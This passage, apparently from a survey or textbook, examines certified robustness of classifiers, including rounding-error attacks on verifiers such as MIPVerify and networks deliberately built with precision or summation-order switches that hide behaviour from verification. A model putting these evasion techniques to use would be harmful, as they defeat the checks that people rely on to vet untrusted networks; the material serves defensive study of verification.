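Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the error. They also describe a way to test whether an attack is too weak. A researcher retrains the network's last layer so that every input has a misclassified neighbour within the limit, then counts how often the attack finds one. The attack used in the defence's original evaluation found one in only 60% of cases.

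Fort instead questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture, he showed two images altered within the 8/255 limit and asked the audience to choose each image's class from a short list. Most people chose the same wrong class as the network. If a change alters what people see, the network's new answer may not be a mistake. Two chosen images are little evidence of how often this happens, but they show that $r(x)$ depends on the original label still being right after the change.

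### Rounding errors inside certified radii

A certificate usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. For a linear classifier with score $a + b$, the input (1, 0) has score 1 and its $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.70710678118…. A computer that keeps seven decimal places would report a certified radius of 0.7071068, which is slightly too large. A change of size 0.70710679 is within that radius and can flip the class.

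Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such changes systematically. Their method finds the direction in which the boundary is nearest, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values close to the certified radius. It found mistakes inside the certified radius in more than 50% of tests on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear support vector machine for MNIST, and up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. The networks and images were ordinary and not designed to cause errors.

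For these rates, the size of each change was computed with ordinary computer arithmetic, which can itself round down. When Jin and colleagues required the true size to be inside the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero, so some certificates were false.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They took an image for which the verifier could prove robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. Some altered version of the darkened image then had a margin barely above zero. Random changes of about two ten-millionths to that version often pushed the running network's margin below zero.

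The test covered 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five standard ways of running the same network, for 320 cases. The verifier's claim was false in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left a safety margin that the complete verifier didn't have.

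Rounding errors in the last few digits hardly affect a mean certified radius or a certified accuracy on ordinary test images. They matter when an attacker can choose inputs for which the proof barely succeeds. Rounding errors can also be larger, and those that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from about $10^{-13}$ to 1,000, depending on the model and data.

### Proofs about a different program from the one that runs

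Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may prove a property of the network as a formula in real numbers, rather than of the program that computes it on particular hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) drew this distinction in *No Soundness in the Real World* and built networks for which the two behave completely differently.

The simplest method uses the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent $2^{24} + 1$, so it rounds to $2^{24}$ and the result is 0. In double precision the result is 1. A unit that computes this sum can detect the precision and switch on hidden behaviour. One MNIST network built this way was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision.

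The order of addition can act as a switch too. In single precision, $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1, although it contains the same three terms. Software libraries choose the order for speed, and the choice can change with the number of images processed together. The table shows the accuracy of one network with a switch of this kind, under two libraries:

| Images at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
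|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier setups, including versions of β-CROWN, on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten detected the switch in this network because their bounds happened to cover both results. Six missed a harder version, and all ten missed both the hardest version and the precision switch. None of the eight tested environments activated the hardest switch, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still cover it because it is hard to know every order that real hardware might use.

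The proofs that missed the order switches were true of the formula, but it was a mistake to apply them to every program that computes it. These networks needed a malicious designer, so they don't show that ordinary networks behave this way. They matter most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

Some verifiers have also given wrong answers because of errors in their calculations. Jia and Rinard note that other researchers had found that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally returned incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned "not a number" on networks with some connections removed. Zombori and colleagues designed a network to cause numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. In tests by Szász and colleagues, the network led MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly to give wrong answers, but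 not β-CROWN in double precision, DeepPoly or DeepZ.

Researchers can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple way to detect a false proof. If any of several verifiers is unsound, a researcher who keeps the largest certified radius may therefore keep a false one. Attacking the certified inputs is a useful check, because finding a misclassified input within the radius refutes the certificate.

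### Remedies for rounding and their cost

The simplest way to allow for error is to verify a slightly larger region than the one claimed, for example by proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming 0.09999. Jia and Rinard point out that this gives no guarantee, because nobody has bounded the error. Jin and colleagues still successfully attacked some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius.

Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove rounding from the verifier, but when Jia and Rinard wrote, nobody had shown that it was fast enough for large networks. The deployed network would also need exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

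Directed rounding is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. In the seven-decimal example, it would report a radius of 0.7071067 instead of 0.7071068. Jin and colleagues recommend this approach for computing certified radii. But to cover a deployed network, the bounds must also account for how that network runs, including its precision and order of addition. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the worst result, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They conclude that useful guarantees will probably require fixed, predictable hardware and software.

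A fourth approach restricts the network to coarsely spaced numbers. If all activations are multiples of 0.25 and all weights are multiples of 0.5, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.125. As long as the computing error stays below 0.0625, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.125 recovers the exact answer, so the verifier and the program compute the same result. The drawback is that this requires a different kind of network, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

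### The case against treating certificates as security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. They object to what people infer from correct certificates, and warn of "security theater", in which users reassured by a guarantee neglect other protections.

Their main argument concerns inputs that arrive after testing. A researcher using a test set knows each label and starts from an unaltered input, but whoever runs a deployed classifier knows neither the correct label nor whether the input has been altered. An attacker might take the point (3, 4), which the linear classifier in the first section correctly labels positive, and move it by 5 to (0, 0). The score there is −5, so the classifier labels it negative with a certified radius of 1. The certificate is correct, but it applies to the wrong answer that the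 attacker caused. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has altered the input.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack on certified defences. The attack changes an image by more than the original certificate covers, but the result still looks natural to people. The altered image can then receive a certificate for the wrong class.

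The second argument is that attackers needn't respect the certified norm. For an input with $d$ coordinates, an $\ell_p$ certificate of radius $r$ guarantees an $\ell_q$ radius of only

$$\min\left(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\, 1\right) r$$

An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 8/255, about 0.031, on any image. Changing one coordinate by 0.04 exceeds that radius. An $\ell_1$ certificate of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 1/3,072, less than a tenth of one brightness level.

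Certified radii are also small in absolute terms. Cullen and colleagues say that changes too small for anyone to notice can often fall outside them, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes the same criticism of randomized smoothing. A user may also not know how to interpret a radius of 2, because every other image in the dataset could lie within that distance, or none of them.

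Certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search. Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing them only to people with trusted access. This would help against attackers who can only query the classifier, but an attacker who has the network and knows the certification method can compute the certificates without permission.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that some protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence could cancel the benefit. A better reply follows from the definition of a certificate. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most $\epsilon$, and the input that arrives has a certified radius larger than $\epsilon$. The original input is then inside the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error.

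A system could therefore accept only answers whose certified radius exceeds $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 5$, it would reject the answer at (0, 0), whose radius is 1. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant under attacks within the certified size, so their claim that a certificate provides no inherent security is too strong. But the rule works only if $\epsilon$ and the norm match what the attacker can do, which a certificate cannot show. It also requires certifying every input as it arrives, which is slow with randomized smoothing.

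Certified accuracy can also change after testing. For example, it can fall if a new camera produces darker photographs than those in the test set, even if each new certificate is valid.

### Certifying only the class an attacker wants to escape

A spammer wants a filter to classify spam as legitimate and has no reason to want legitimate mail classified as spam. Malware authors and fraudsters have similar incentives. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, describes classifiers that provide certified guarantees only for the sensitive class, which is the class such an attacker wants to escape. For the other class, the goal is just high accuracy on unaltered inputs.

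This makes certification much easier because the score can be a convex function, which never falls below any of its tangent lines. For example, $x^2 - 1$ is convex, and its positive values can stand for spam. DeepFool's first step from $x = 3$ followed the tangent to zero, a distance of 1.33, and stopped short of the boundary. A convex score can't reach zero before its tangent does, so 1.33 is a valid certificate.

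On the negative side, the method gives no guarantee because the tangent can reach zero well beyond the boundary, as it did for DeepFool at $x = 0.1$.

A convex score alone would limit the other class to a convex region, so the classifier first applies a fixed transformation $\varphi$ to the input. The certified radius is then

$$r_p(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\text{Lip}_p(\varphi)\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_{p,*}}$$

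The numerator is the convex score $g$, and the denominator is the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ times the dual norm of the score's gradient (the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$). The formula gives a radius for any $\ell_p$ norm and requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which takes milliseconds. On cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, Pfrommer reports competitive $\ell_1$ radii and comparable $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii, although most competing methods were designed for one norm.

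Convex networks are still difficult to train. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that some convex classifier perfectly separates all the training images of cats and dogs without any transformation, but the one they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy. The certificates also don't cover an attacker who wants a rival's legitimate email marked as spam. A message that the filter passes as legitimate never has a certificate, so certificates can't be used to decide whether to trust such a message. The method is most useful before deployment, for measuring how much a spammer would have to change known spam to get it past the filter.

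In text, the natural way to measure that change is to count edits. A certificate of 5 might mean that no replacement of up to five words alters the prediction, and a certificate for edit distance also covers insertions and deletions. Cullen and colleagues name edit distance among the threat models that certification should cover beyond $\ell_p$ norms. Randomized smoothing can provide such certificates by deleting words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of being kept in each copy of a message, and 95% of copies get the label "spam". If an attacker replaces five words, $0.9^5$, or 59%, of copies contain none of the replaced words and get the same label as before. The other 41% might all change, but "spam" still wins at least 54% of the vote. With six replacements the guaranteed share drops to 48%, less than a majority, so the certificate stops at five. But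 the count ignores meaning. Replacing one word can reverse what a film review says, and then a classifier that keeps its answer is wrong.
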